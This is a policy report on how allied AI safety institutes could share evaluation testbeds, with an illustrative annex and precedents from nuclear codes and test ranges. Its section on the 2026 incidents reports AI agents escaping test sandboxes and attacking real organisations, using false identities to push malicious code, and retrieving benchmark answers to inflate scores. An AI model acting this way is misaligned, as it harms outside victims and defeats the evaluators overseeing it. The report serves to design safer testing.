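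Two allies, Britain and Canada, have gone further than the American texts on access to computers. In January 2024 their ministries responsible for AI concluded the memorandum in the UK Government's *UK-Canada cooperation in AI compute* (2024), which covers the processing power, storage and networks that AI needs. Four months later they agreed on a wider partnership on AI safety. The UK Government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) lists a secondment scheme, joint research and "shared priority access to the UK's new compute resource". The British institute was to share part of its own allocation. This is a rare case of one government offering another access to a particular facility, though the facility supplies computing power and is not itself a testbed.

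Canada and the United Kingdom said in December 2025 that their institutes would keep working together, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom strengthen ties on quantum and digital infrastructure* (2025). They renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists three priorities: common standards for AI security, better arrangements for sharing information, and wider technical cooperation. Under the third, the institutes will hold regular exchanges on model capabilities and evaluation methods, and will explore staff exchanges and "coordinated evaluation activities".

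The renewal is firmer on regular contact than the American deals are, but weaker on almost everything else a testbed needs. "Coordinated" evaluations could mean that the institutes test the same model separately and compare results. Secondments, a new initiative in 2024, are again something to explore. The announcement does not mention computing power, so Canada cannot infer from it that the earlier priority access continues.

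The most useful idea in the arrangement between Britain and Canada is how they intend to share sensitive reports, which is through "appropriate Five Eyes channels", meaning the intelligence partnership that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. These countries already have rules and secure systems for exchanging secrets, so their testing institutes do not have to invent new ones. The United States could use the same wording with any of the other four members, but it would need another channel for Japan and South Korea, which are not in the partnership.

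Australia's recent memoranda are similar in scope. The one with Britain covers expertise and best practices for testing, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The Australian Government says the one with Canada provides for exchanging information on "methods, tools and evaluations", but exchanging information about tools does not give either country permission to use the other's.

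### What the texts leave out

The published texts and official summaries do not set out the terms on which one institute could use another's testbed. The table gives the closest wording for each missing term.

| Missing term | Nearest wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Shared approach to "infrastructures" (US-UK, 2024) | Which networks and question sets are on loan |
| Access rights | Access to British computing power (UK-Canada, 2024) | Who may log in, and to what |
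| Priority of use | "Shared priority access" to the same computers | Who goes first when both need them |
| Ownership of tasks and results | None | Who may reuse an improved test |
| Publication | None | Whether the owner can block a finding |
| Export permission | Cooperation within national law (2025 deals) | Who obtains a licence, and when |
| Incident notice | Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports (UK-Canada, 2026) | What to report, and how soon |
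| Liability | None | Who pays if an AI agent damages outside systems |

The AI deals are short because they are political texts covering many technologies, and a memorandum of understanding can contain much more detail. The US Department of Defense's older *Memorandum of Understanding* with South Korea on defending military computer networks has separate articles on management, channels of communication and visits, financial arrangements, contracts, and the disclosure and use of information. Its headings make a good checklist for a testbed annex, although the two defence ministries wrote it for their own needs and some of its detail would be excessive for a loan of test software.

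### An illustrative testbed annex

The annex below is an illustration that no government has signed or proposed, and its numbers are starting points for negotiation. The annex assumes that one institute (the Owner) lends a simulated network and a question set to another (the User) under an existing non-binding memorandum.

1. Status. This annex records the Participants' intentions and creates no legal obligations. The memorandum prevails over it.
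2. Inventory. The Owner intends to lend only the items in the attached list, which gives the version, location, sensitivity and responsible official for each.
3. Use. The User intends to use the items only to measure what AI models can do, and not to train models. It intends to consult the Owner before relying on a result in a regulatory decision.
4. Access. The Owner intends to give accounts to the User's named staff. Each Participant obtains permission from developers for the models it tests.
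5. Priority. The Owner intends to reserve 15 working days a quarter for the User. It may take days back for an urgent test and intends to replace them within 30 days.
6. Ownership. The Owner keeps the tasks, including any changes the User makes to them. Each Participant keeps the results of its own tests, and both may use the results of joint tests.
7. Publication. A Participant intends to show the other its draft 10 working days before publishing results. The other may ask it to remove details that would reveal the tasks or help an attacker, but not to change the findings.
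8. Export. Each Participant's export laws apply. The Owner intends to obtain any licence before transferring an item. The User does not intend to pass items to others without the Owner's written consent.
9. Incidents. A Participant that discovers a leak, an escape from the sandbox or a fault that affects scores intends to stop the affected tests and tell the other within 24 hours.
10. Costs and damage. Each Participant intends to pay its own costs, subject to available funds, and to bear its own losses. The Participant that runs a test intends to deal with claims from outsiders.
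11. Review and ending. The responsible officials intend to update the inventory every three months. Either Participant may end a loan at once by written notice. The User then intends to return or delete the items within 30 days, and both intend to go on protecting confidential material.

The status line repeats what the memorandum already establishes because the annex contains deadlines and specific duties, which Commerce Department lawyers count among the signs of a binding agreement. The disclaimer and the repeated use of "intends to" counteract these signs.

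The inventory gives a version for each item because institutes that use different versions may get different scores. A copy of Zero Energy with the router error corrected, for example, would be a different test. The location shows whether the User receives a copy or logs in to the Owner's machines. The inventory is a separate attachment so that technical staff can change it and the participants have a better chance of keeping it unpublished.

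The limits on use are likely to be the hardest part to negotiate with the United States. One of the American centre's tasks is to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of US technology, and it may want a veto over any regulatory use of its tests. An ally whose institute advises a regulator could not accept such a veto. Consultation is a compromise in which the Owner receives a warning and can object, but the User decides. The ban on training models on the test questions keeps them usable as a test.

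Access goes to named people, so the Owner can close one account without ending the whole loan. The sentence about developers makes clear that borrowing a testbed does not give the User any models to test in it, since the 2024 announcement of shared "model access" could easily suggest otherwise.

The draft's priority clause replaces the British-Canadian phrase "shared priority access" with a number of days. The Owner can still take the testbed back when a developer offers a new model at short notice, because few institutes would lend it otherwise. The draft promises the User replacement days, but these only partly make up for the lost time. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 11 days after releasing the model, and a User that lost its place during such a period would get it back too late to advise anyone before the weights were public.

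Under the ownership line, the User gives up ownership of its improvements to the tasks. This keeps one authoritative version of each test and avoids arguments about who wrote what, but it also gives the User less reason to improve the tasks. Joint ownership would be fairer if the User's staff will do much of the building, but both institutes would then need to approve later loans to third countries. If the two governments have a science and technology agreement with terms on intellectual property, the annex should refer to those terms.

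Publication needs a short deadline because results on AI models go out of date quickly. The Owner may object only to the publication of dangerous or revealing details. Without that limit, an institute could lend its testbed to an ally and then suppress an unwelcome result about one of its own country's companies.

The export line has a precedent in the memorandum on a Joint Data Exchange Center that the United States and Russia planned in 2000, which the White House (2000) described as subject to the export laws of each country. The testbed annex also specifies who applies for an export licence and when, because even close allies may need one if the network contains working attack software. It also bars the User from passing the items on, for example to another member of the Network.

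The 24-hour deadline for reporting an incident starts at discovery, because nobody can report a leak they have not noticed. The line covers scoring faults as well as security failures, because if the Owner finds an error in the network and does not mention it, the User may publish a wrong result in good faith. The requirement to stop the affected tests matters most when an AI agent has reached the internet, because it can then act against real people and organisations, as UK AISI has disclosed agents doing.

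The words "subject to available funds" also have a precedent in the American-Russian memorandum, which made spending on the centre's building and equipment depend on authorisation by Congress or the Russian government where their laws required it. The rule that each side bears its own losses is simple, but it is hard on the Owner, which could lose a question set it spent months writing through the User's carelessness. The rule also doesn't bind outsiders. If an escaped agent damaged a company's computers, the company could still sue either institute, and under a non-binding annex the other institute could refuse to contribute.

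A quarterly review suits testbeds better than the yearly talks in the 2025 deal, since a new model can make a test obsolete within months. The right to end a loan at once is needed because the 180-day period applies to the memorandum as a whole and does not require anyone to return borrowed material. Deletion remains the weakest promise in the annex because the Owner cannot reliably check that the User has kept no copy. For its most sensitive items, the Owner may prefer to let the User log in remotely instead of handing over a copy.

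## Choosing what to share and keeping it secure

The five main ways to share a testbed are allowing remote login, publishing its software, exchanging results, hosting a partner's staff and handing over the tests. The table starts with the option that exposes the fewest of the owner's secrets.

| Way of sharing | What the borrower learns | What the owner learns | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source harness | How the software runs and scores tests | Nothing about the borrower's tests | A hidden flaw that reaches every user |
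| Results only | Scores and an outline of the method | The same about the partner's tests | Scores that nobody can check |
| Remote runs | Scores, and sometimes logs | Which models the borrower tests, and how they perform | An AI agent that gets out of the host's network |
| Visiting staff | Much of what the host's experts know | The visitor's methods | Knowledge that the host cannot take back |
| Full transfer of tasks | Every question and answer | Little about how the borrower uses them | A leak that ruins the test |

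### Open-source software

UK AISI's harness, Inspect, has been free to download since April 2024. A partner installs it on its own computers, writes tasks or loads existing ones, connects a model and runs the test. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation offers a similar public tool, Project Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese developer Moonshot AI). The Network used both tools in a pilot joint test. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues judge that sharing such tools is unlikely to expose sensitive information (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). The code contains instructions for running a test but no secret questions, and UK AISI does not see how partners use it.

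UK AISI has since published much more of its testing software. It released dozens of ready-made tests in November 2024, a toolkit for building sandboxes in August 2025 and parts of its own research software in June 2026. AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted its tools, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

The main danger is a flaw in the code, which would affect everyone who uses it. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a collaborator could deliberately hide a backdoor in shared infrastructure. Publishing the code makes a backdoor easier to detect, but only if someone reads the code. A partner should therefore review each new version before installing it. It should also treat the ready-made tests as practice material, because new models may have trained on them.

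### Exchanging results

Each institute runs its own test, removes sensitive details, and sends its partner the scores and a description of the method, but not the questions. This arrangement needs no shared network and little preparation, but a partner that doubts a score cannot repeat the test to check it.

Results can also be sensitive. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, points out that leaked results could lead malicious actors to lines of research they would not otherwise have considered promising. Results on an unreleased model could also help its developer's competitors, so the developer might stop cooperating with an institute that passed them on.

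### Remote runs and sequestered testing

In a remote run, the borrower chooses a model and the settings, and the host runs the test on its own machines and returns the scores. The questions stay with the host. In exchange, the host learns which models worry the borrower and how well they perform.

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme, the "sequestered testbed" that it launched in July 2026, works in a similar way. MeriTalk describes two ways to take part:

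- A data provider submits an original dataset and a task based on it. NIST runs leading models on the task and reports how they performed.
- A model provider submits a model. NIST runs it on the growing collection of datasets and reports how it compares with other models, without letting any model train on the data.

Neither kind of participant has to give its material to the other, but both have to trust NIST. The programme is open to organisations and individuals that accept its rules, so an allied institute could probably ask to join without a memorandum. But the first tests would be of limited use to it. They cover models that process both images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety, rather than the cyberattack and weapons questions that most concern governments.

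Remote runs can reveal more about the host than it intended. In April 2026, UK AISI placed an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified the organisation running it, one of the operators, and the timing of some of the institute's research. A partner that could read the agent's logs would have learned the same things. A host should therefore run guests' tests on separate machines that hold no trace of its other work.

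### Hiding the data from both sides

In March 2026, CAISI began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Such methods could let one institute test another's model without either seeing the other's material.

One way to do this is with a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. A test in an enclave would work as follows:

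1. The two sides agree on the program that will run the test and on what it may release, such as a single total score.
2. The enclave loads the program and produces a signed record of the code it is running.
3. The owner of the questions and the holder of the model each check that record, then send in their material in encrypted form.
4. The enclave decrypts the material, runs the test and releases only the agreed output.

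Bucknall and colleagues note that early demonstrations suggest such environments can keep test data private. But both sides have to trust the chip's maker, and secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. If a model gets a low score because a question was badly worded, nobody can read its answer and notice the problem. Enclaves therefore suit finished question sets, such as DualChem's chemistry questions, better than simulated networks, where staff need to see what an agent is doing and stop it if necessary.

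### Visiting staff

A host can clear a partner's expert to enter the building, assign them to a project and let them work alongside its own testers. This is the best way to pass on skills that nobody has written down, such as how to recognise when a run failed because of a faulty tool. The host also learns how the visitor's institute works.

A host institute can limit a visitor's access to one test, but it cannot control what they overhear or remember. Bucknall and colleagues describe a similar problem with inspectors, who might enter a data centre to check its computing power and also learn about its security systems. Before the visit, the institutes should agree which projects the visitor may join and which similar work they should avoid for a time after going home.

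### Handing over the tests

In a full transfer, the owner prepares a numbered version of the task suite, obtains any export licence required and sends an encrypted copy. The borrower installs the suite and runs it on any model it chooses. This gives the borrower the most independence and lets it inspect every question for errors. But the owner loses control of the copy and may not learn about a leak until long afterwards.

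Test questions can leak if someone puts them on a public website, where an AI developer's software collects them as training data. Testing can also expose them, because an institute that tests a model on its developer's servers has to send the questions there. The developer could then keep them unless its agreement with the institute forbids it.

An AI agent can also publish test material by itself. In a UK AISI test in July 2026, one agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing website, for other agents working on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and material it had left, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

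If a model then trains on the leaked tasks, the borrower and the owner may both mistake its higher score for real progress. A model can also get an inflated score without training on the tasks if it finds the answers during the test. The Indian Express reports that in July 2026 two of OpenAI's experimental agents exploited weaknesses in their test environment and retrieved benchmark answers from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets.

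Two precautions would make leaks easier to detect. The owner can put a different string of random characters in each borrower's copy and search for those strings online. It can also withhold some questions of the same difficulty. If a model does much better on the shared questions than on the withheld ones, it has probably seen the shared ones before.

### Deciding which items to share

Thurnherr proposes two questions for deciding what the British and American institutes should share with the Network. Does the information include a company's proprietary material? If it leaked, could it help someone build more capable AI or increase risks to national security? If the answer to both is no, the institutes should share it. A clear yes to either means withholding it from the Network for now, and uncertain cases need individual decisions. The answers produce three tiers:

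| Tier | Examples | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Evaluation standards; tools such as Inspect; definitions of an AI incident | Share with the whole Network |
| "Gray Area" | Detailed test methods, including tasks; results on models already released | Decide case by case |
| "High Trust" | Results on unreleased models; access to those models; reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Withhold from the Network, but perhaps share with particular allies |

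A bilateral memorandum is most useful for the second and third tiers, because the institutes can share the first with everyone. Thurnherr admits that the categories are broad and need dividing. For example, "evaluation infrastructure" is in the first tier because of tools like Inspect, but it could also include a simulated network such as Zero Energy, which is far more sensitive. A testbed agreement therefore has to classify individual items.

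Thurnherr also gives a reason not to share everything, even with a trusted ally. If every institute uses the same methods, they may all miss the same mistakes. Two allies could share one simulated network and still write separate question sets on the same subject, which would give them an independent check.

Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas in which rivals such as the United States and China could cooperate: ways to verify claims about AI systems, shared protocols, infrastructure, and evaluations. They find verification and protocols easier to cooperate on than the other two, though they do not advise rivals to avoid infrastructure or evaluations. Protocols mostly contain common knowledge, while a test of cyberattack skills can reveal what a government knows about weaknesses in its own systems.

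Their finding applies only partly to allies, as the four risks behind it show:

- Shared work could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere. This risk is much the same whoever the partner is, although the authors think evaluations are unlikely to cause it directly.
- The partner could gain more than the owner. Allies worry less about this, but their companies still compete.
- The work could expose secrets. An ally is less likely to misuse them, but a spy or a careless employee could still take them from the ally's systems.
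- The partner could sabotage the work. This is much less likely between allies, unless a hostile state has broken into the ally's network.

Allies can therefore share testing infrastructure and evaluations that rivals probably could not, and the American and British institutes have jointly tested models since 2024. But allies still have good reason to be careful with cyber and weapons tests, which could expose secrets. The four risks also don't include accidents caused by the tested model, which can happen even when the partners are friendly.

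### Classified and nuclear-related tests

CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, signed in May 2026, support testing in classified environments. Edwards reports that evaluators from across the US government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts on AI and national security. This arrangement is for American agencies, so an ally would need a separate way to take part.

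Before the United States can share ordinary classified information with an ally, the two governments must agree on how to protect each other's secrets. The American agency that owns the information must then approve its release to the ally. The ally's staff also need security clearances, and both sides need approved rooms and computer networks.

Nuclear weapons information needs a separate channel because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 classes it as Restricted Data, which the United States can share with an ally only under an agreement for cooperation that covers it. Britain has had such an agreement, usually called the Mutual Defence Agreement, since 1958. Japan and South Korea have agreements on civil nuclear energy, but these do not give them access to weapons designs. The Energy Department controls much of this information, so CAISI could not by itself offer an ally an AI test that involves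 nuclear weapons information.

A model's answers may also be secret. If a model correctly explains part of a weapon's design, the testers may have to protect the log as carefully as the answer key. For most allies, the practical choice is to exchange only results. The American side would run the test and send a short conclusion that officials had approved for release, such as whether the model gives more help than its predecessor. The ally would have to take that conclusion on trust, but it could partly check it by building its own unclassified test of related skills.

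### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic (the American developer of the Claude models) and UK AISI each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real targets during cyber tests. The causes differed:

| Tester | How the agents reached the internet | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They exploited an unknown flaw in the sandbox | They entered Hugging Face's systems |
| Anthropic | A partner's test environment was connected by mistake | Three incidents reported in July, a fourth by September |
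| UK AISI | The institute had given them access deliberately | 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs |

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations in six of those runs. Claude's instructions described the test as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left the connection open. Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise, though one model continued its attack after recognising that its target was real.

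The fourth incident also happened in an environment built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), OpenAI's models had also reached the internet through a misconfiguration at Irregular. A testbed shared between governments could cause the same problem, since one fault in it would affect every institute that uses it.

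UK AISI discovered its incident on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. The institute had been testing seven models on two simulated networks. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave elsewhere, because the institute had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. Some agents also used what others had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

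In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. In its report, the institute blames instructions that did not forbid the agents from acting against outsiders, a setup error that led some agents to believe the task had no legitimate solution, and a lack of live monitoring. It also acknowledges that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

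Relying on newer models to behave better would be unwise. Only the most recent of the three models in Anthropic's July report stopped once it had identified its target as real, which made the company somewhat optimistic. But in September, UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out such unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### Rules for the network

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. An ally that wants to bring such a model into a shared testbed will have to meet them, so they are a sensible minimum for the testbed's own rules:

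1. The sandbox has no internet access by default. It connects only to the model, and the access keys stay outside.
2. Testers verify the connection before every evaluation.
3. Under close supervision, the model itself first tries to escape from the sandbox, so that testers can find weaknesses.
4. Testers confirm that each task has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when it does not.
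5. The instructions state which targets and actions the test allows. They tell the model not to use the internet and do not merely claim that it has no access.
6. A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, ends any run that goes out of bounds and alerts a person.

UK AISI has adopted similar changes. It now requires a justification for internet access, monitors tests as they run and designs them assuming that a capable model may go beyond its instructions. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in the agency's statement that detecting incidents after the fact would not be enough.

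The partners also have to decide who carries out each rule. In a remote run, the host controls the network and the borrower writes the instructions. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular arose from this kind of split in responsibilities. Before each series of tests, an official from each side should therefore sign a short record of the network settings, and the borrower should check that its instructions match them.

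The monitor conflicts with secrecy because a host that runs it can read the borrower's entire test. As a compromise, the borrower can run the detailed monitor while the host watches network traffic and keeps the power to disconnect the machines. For a dangerous cyber test, the host should insist on that power even if the borrower objects, since any attack would come from the host's network.

### Notice and liability

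UK AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. Later that day, it disabled all its users' access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It made the incident public a week later, on 4 August. Anthropic took longer to find its incidents, the earliest from April. It identified them on Friday 24 July and informed Irregular and the affected organisations the following Monday. The two organisations it could initially reach had not noticed the intrusions.

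A rule requiring partners to give notice within 24 hours of discovery would therefore need someone on duty at weekends. It would not shorten the three months before discovery, which only monitoring can do. The notice should go to every institute that uses the testbed, since the same fault may have affected their runs. It should also go to the model's developer, the outside victims and the national cyber agencies in the countries involved. The first message should be brief and go out before anyone knows the cause.

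Partners also need a plan for pauses in testing. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), resumed most of its evaluation work only around the start of October. An ally that depended on AISI's machines could have lost about two months of testing. Such an ally should keep a smaller test of its own to run during a pause.

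Liability is hard to assign because several organisations can contribute to one accident. Anthropic wrote the inaccurate instructions, and Irregular ran the environment with the open connection. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is a good approach to repairs, but it does not settle who should pay if a victim seeks compensation. This question matters in practice because, in the most serious incident, Claude reached several hundred rows of a real company's data.

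The fairest way to divide liability depends on how the partners share the testbed. After a full transfer, the borrower controls both the network and the instructions, so it should normally deal with claims. In a remote run, the host should answer for faults in the network and the borrower for faults in its instructions. If a visitor follows the host's procedures, the host should bear the cost. Writing down this division, even in a non-binding memorandum, would help prevent arguments later.

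Partners also need evidence to divide responsibility for an incident. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises organisations to check whether they could reconstruct an agent's instructions, tools, passwords and outside contacts from their records. In a remote run, the host may hold the network logs while the borrower holds the instructions, so both should agree to preserve their records after an incident.

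The two governments should also decide in advance whether an outside investigator may see those records. Anthropic has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to its transcripts and permission to hear confidential information from its staff, initially for eight weeks. The governments could arrange something similar for unclassified tests, but a classified test would require an investigator with clearance from both.

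## Terms of use and costs at earlier shared test facilities

Under the illustrative annex, each participant pays its own costs. Governments and universities that shared test facilities in other fields have often chosen different rules. The table compares four such facilities.

| | Military test ranges | Nuclear safety software | FABRIC computer network | Electric-vehicle laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
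| Instrument | Memorandum or other formal agreement under a 2001 law | Five-year implementing agreements | US research grant and terms of use | Letter of intent, 2011 |
| Members | The United States and any partner that signs | More than 20 countries | US universities and four hosts abroad | US Energy Department and European Commission |
| Access | Reciprocal, for defence equipment | Copies for safety work | Research and education | Each side runs its own laboratory |
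| Payment | User pays direct costs, and indirect costs if agreed | Yearly fee plus technical work | Free to users | No rule on charges |
| Ownership of results | Left to each agreement | Shared out in an annex | Meant for open research | No rule in the letter |

### Military test ranges

Section 2350l of Title 10 of the U.S. Code allows the Secretary of Defense, with the agreement of the Secretary of State, to sign a memorandum with another country on testing defence equipment at each other's facilities. The arrangement must be reciprocal, so a country can buy time at an American range under this law only if it offers its own ranges in return.

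The visitor always pays the host's direct costs. The U.S. Code defines these as costs that staff can easily trace to a particular piece of work and that "would not have been incurred if such use had not occurred". They can include labour, electricity, and any equipment the test uses up or damages. The host may also charge indirect costs, such as supervision and the general running of the base, but only to the extent the memorandum specifies.

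Money the United States collects goes back to the accounts that paid for the facility. Without this exception, a range would have to hand the money to the Treasury, as US agencies generally do, and would lose part of its budget every time it hosted a visitor. Before CAISI agrees to charge an ally, it should confirm that it could keep the payment.

Each memorandum has to settle which country goes first when two want the same range, and who owns the results, because the law does not. Congress has not changed the charging rule since it passed the law in December 2001, which suggests that the rule is workable but does not show how much partners use the ranges.

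An ally probably could not rely on this law to test commercial AI models. A chatbot sold to the public is hard to describe as defence equipment, and the Secretary of Defense, rather than the Commerce Department, has the power to sign. The law would fit an AI system built for a weapon or a military network much better.

Private companies can also test at some of these ranges. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, they pay all direct costs, plus any indirect costs the Secretary considers appropriate. A foreign government gets better terms because its memorandum limits the indirect costs in advance.

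### Nuclear safety software

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes simulation software, which it calls codes, to predict how a reactor would behave in an accident. It shares the codes with other countries through two programmes. The Code Applications and Maintenance Program (CAMP) covers codes that model the flow of water, steam and heat. The Cooperative Severe Accident Research Program (CSARP) covers codes for the worst accidents, including the spread of radioactive material. Of the four cases, this one is closest to lending an AI task suite, because one government writes the software and others run copies of it.

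The NRC did not always charge. Callan (1997), in *Commercial Use of NRC-Developed Thermal-Hydraulic Codes by Non-U.S. Organizations*, describes how the terms changed:

- Until the early 1980s, the NRC gave the codes to almost anyone who wanted them.
- In 1983, because the codes had cost so much to develop, it began to ask for work in return. Each member government ran a set number of calculations a year to check a code's predictions.
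- In 1993, it replaced that programme with CAMP and added a cash payment. By 1997, CAMP had 23 member countries, and each still carried out two checks a year.

Under the NRC's *Implementing Agreement Relating to Participation in the Thermal-Hydraulic Code Applications and Maintenance* (2017), the Czech nuclear regulator pays $10,000 a year for five years and submits one assessment report a year, or other work of equal value. In return, it receives the codes, their manuals and all updates released during that time. Each side otherwise pays its own costs, including its staff's travel.

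CSARP costs more and requires more work. Under the NRC's *Implementing Agreement* (2016), the Czech regulator pays $25,000 a year and shares the results of its research on severe accidents. It must also give the NRC every correction and modification it makes to the codes, with enough documentation for the NRC to evaluate them.

Members have their own copies of the codes, so they don't have to queue to use them, but they do compete for the NRC's attention when they want something fixed. Under CAMP, a committee of members' representatives ranks the errors and proposed improvements, and the NRC works through the list as far as its resources allow. A shared AI testbed would need a similar list, since one partner might want a scoring error fixed while another wanted a new task.

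The fees appear to cover only part of what the cooperation costs. In an undated briefing, the NRC said it spent $3.9 million a year on about 90 agreements with 22 countries, while foreign participants contributed about $1.1 million to research it sponsored in the United States. CAMP and CSARP accounted for 41 of those agreements. The members' work may be worth more to the NRC than their money, because more users run the codes on more kinds of reactor data and find errors that the NRC's staff might miss. CAMP and its predecessor have produced more than 200 published reports, according to the NRC's *The Code Application and Maintenance Program (CAMP)*.

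The NRC also controls who holds a copy. Its standard form, the *Non-Disclosure Agreement for a Computer Code of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, requires the recipient to name each user and report any change to the list within 30 days. All users must work in the same country as the official who signs. They may not pass the code to anyone else, even a foreign office of their own organisation, without permission. If they modify the code, they must give their version a different name in reports so that nobody mistakes its results for those of the official version. An AI testbed needs the same rule, because a partner that changes a task and keeps the old name could publish a score that wrongly appears comparable with others.

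The hardest dispute was over commercial use. The NRC barred foreign organisations from using the codes commercially, because it did not want American taxpayers to subsidise competitors of American companies. In 1993, four companies, including Siemens and ABB, asked the NRC to remove the ban. Westinghouse and General Electric objected that removing it would put them at a disadvantage, and the NRC kept the ban.

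But the agreements did not define commercial use. Some members thought the ban covered even safety calculations, and several warned that they might leave. Callan also pointed out that no law stopped someone from making small changes to a mature code, renaming it and giving it to a rival group of users. The NRC's staff therefore proposed to define the ban more narrowly. Foreign users would be able to use the codes to analyse the safety of reactors outside the United States, but not to design new reactors or compete in the American market.

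The NRC considered the question again in 1999, when one option was to lift every restriction on commercial use. NRC (1999) discusses the likely effect on membership. The narrower ban remained in place, and the Czech agreements contain almost the same wording that the staff proposed in 1997. CSARP had more than 25 member nations by 2015, according to the NRC's *Cooperative Severe Accident Research Program (CSARP)* (2015). The compromise seems to have kept the members while still protecting American companies.

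This precedent would help an ally that wants to use American AI tests in regulation. The agreements expressly permit analyses that "can assist regulators", and the NRC's partner in the Czech case is a regulator. So an American agency has already lent its test software for foreign regulation while protecting American companies in other ways. CAISI could reply that the Czech regulator oversees reactors on its own territory, while an ally's AI regulator would mostly be judging American products.

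The two Czech agreements divide intellectual property differently. Under the CAMP agreement, each side owns what its staff create, and the two jointly own what their staff create together. Under the CSARP agreement, each side gets the rights to joint inventions in its own country, and the country where the invention was made has the first option on rights elsewhere. The CAMP rule is the better starting point for AI tests. Dividing rights by territory would suit them badly, because a question set that leaks in one country is spoiled in every country.

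### The FABRIC network testbed

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds FABRIC, an American testbed for experiments on computer networks. Researchers use it to test designs for networks, security and machine learning on equipment that resembles the internet. Its nodes, which are racks of computers, storage and programmable network hardware, are at about 30 sites in the United States and four abroad.

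The foreign nodes came from a separate project, FABRIC Across Borders. The University of Illinois School of Information Sciences (2020) announced a $3 million award and a three-year plan to place nodes at the University of Tokyo, the University of Bristol, the University of Amsterdam and CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva. All four were running by September 2023, according to a FABRIC presentation (2023), so the project met its main goal roughly on time. FABRIC was still advertising user events in 2026.

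The American grant paid for the extension, the partners housed the equipment, and users pay nothing. Grantome, a database of research grants, describes nodes in the partners' own data centres, connected by international networks that the NSF also funds. Bristol planned to put its node inside its existing 5G test network, according to the University of Bristol's *FAB*.

People get access to FABRIC through projects. A project leader, ideally someone who has managed technical research, decides who may join, and members can then request equipment. FABRIC limits use to research and education, and its rules are the same for users at a node and users logging in from another country. The host's own computing rules may add to FABRIC's but cannot weaken them.

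That last term is worth copying. If an ally hosted part of an American AI testbed, both institutes' staff would need to know that the sandbox rules applied in full on the ally's premises. Otherwise a local administrator could open an internet connection that local policy allowed, and an agent could escape the sandbox through it.

A similar rack could also be a compromise between remote login and handing over the tests. The owner would install a simulated network on its own locked machines in the ally's building, and the ally's staff would run their tests there. This would help if the ally's law or its agreements with developers required the model to stay in the country. However, the owner would have to trust the ally not to open the machines.

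Free access is harder to copy. An agency such as the NSF can justify it because FABRIC exists for open research, and a wider group of users produces more research. A government that lends a secret cyber test gains less from each additional user and takes on more risk. FABRIC also shares its hardware and software designs so that other countries can build compatible facilities and connect them, in what FABRIC's *General Questions* calls a "testbed-of-testbeds". Institutes could share harnesses and sandboxes this way, but not the tasks they need to keep secret.

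### The electric-vehicle laboratories

The US Energy Department and the European Commission chose to build two matching laboratories instead of sharing one. In November 2011, they signed a letter of intent to set up one centre at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago and another at the Commission's Joint Research Centre in Ispra, Italy (Hardy, Bohn and colleagues, 2013, *US-EU Joint EV-Smart Grid Interoperability Centers*). The centres would test whether electric cars, chargers and power grids from different manufacturers worked together, and help write common standards.

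The U.S. Department of Energy's two-page *Letter of Intent* creates no legal obligations and makes everything depend on available money and staff. It gives neither side a right to use the other's laboratory and sets no terms on charges or ownership, although it refers to a broader 1997 science agreement between the United States and the European Union. The two sides planned a small task force to work out the details.

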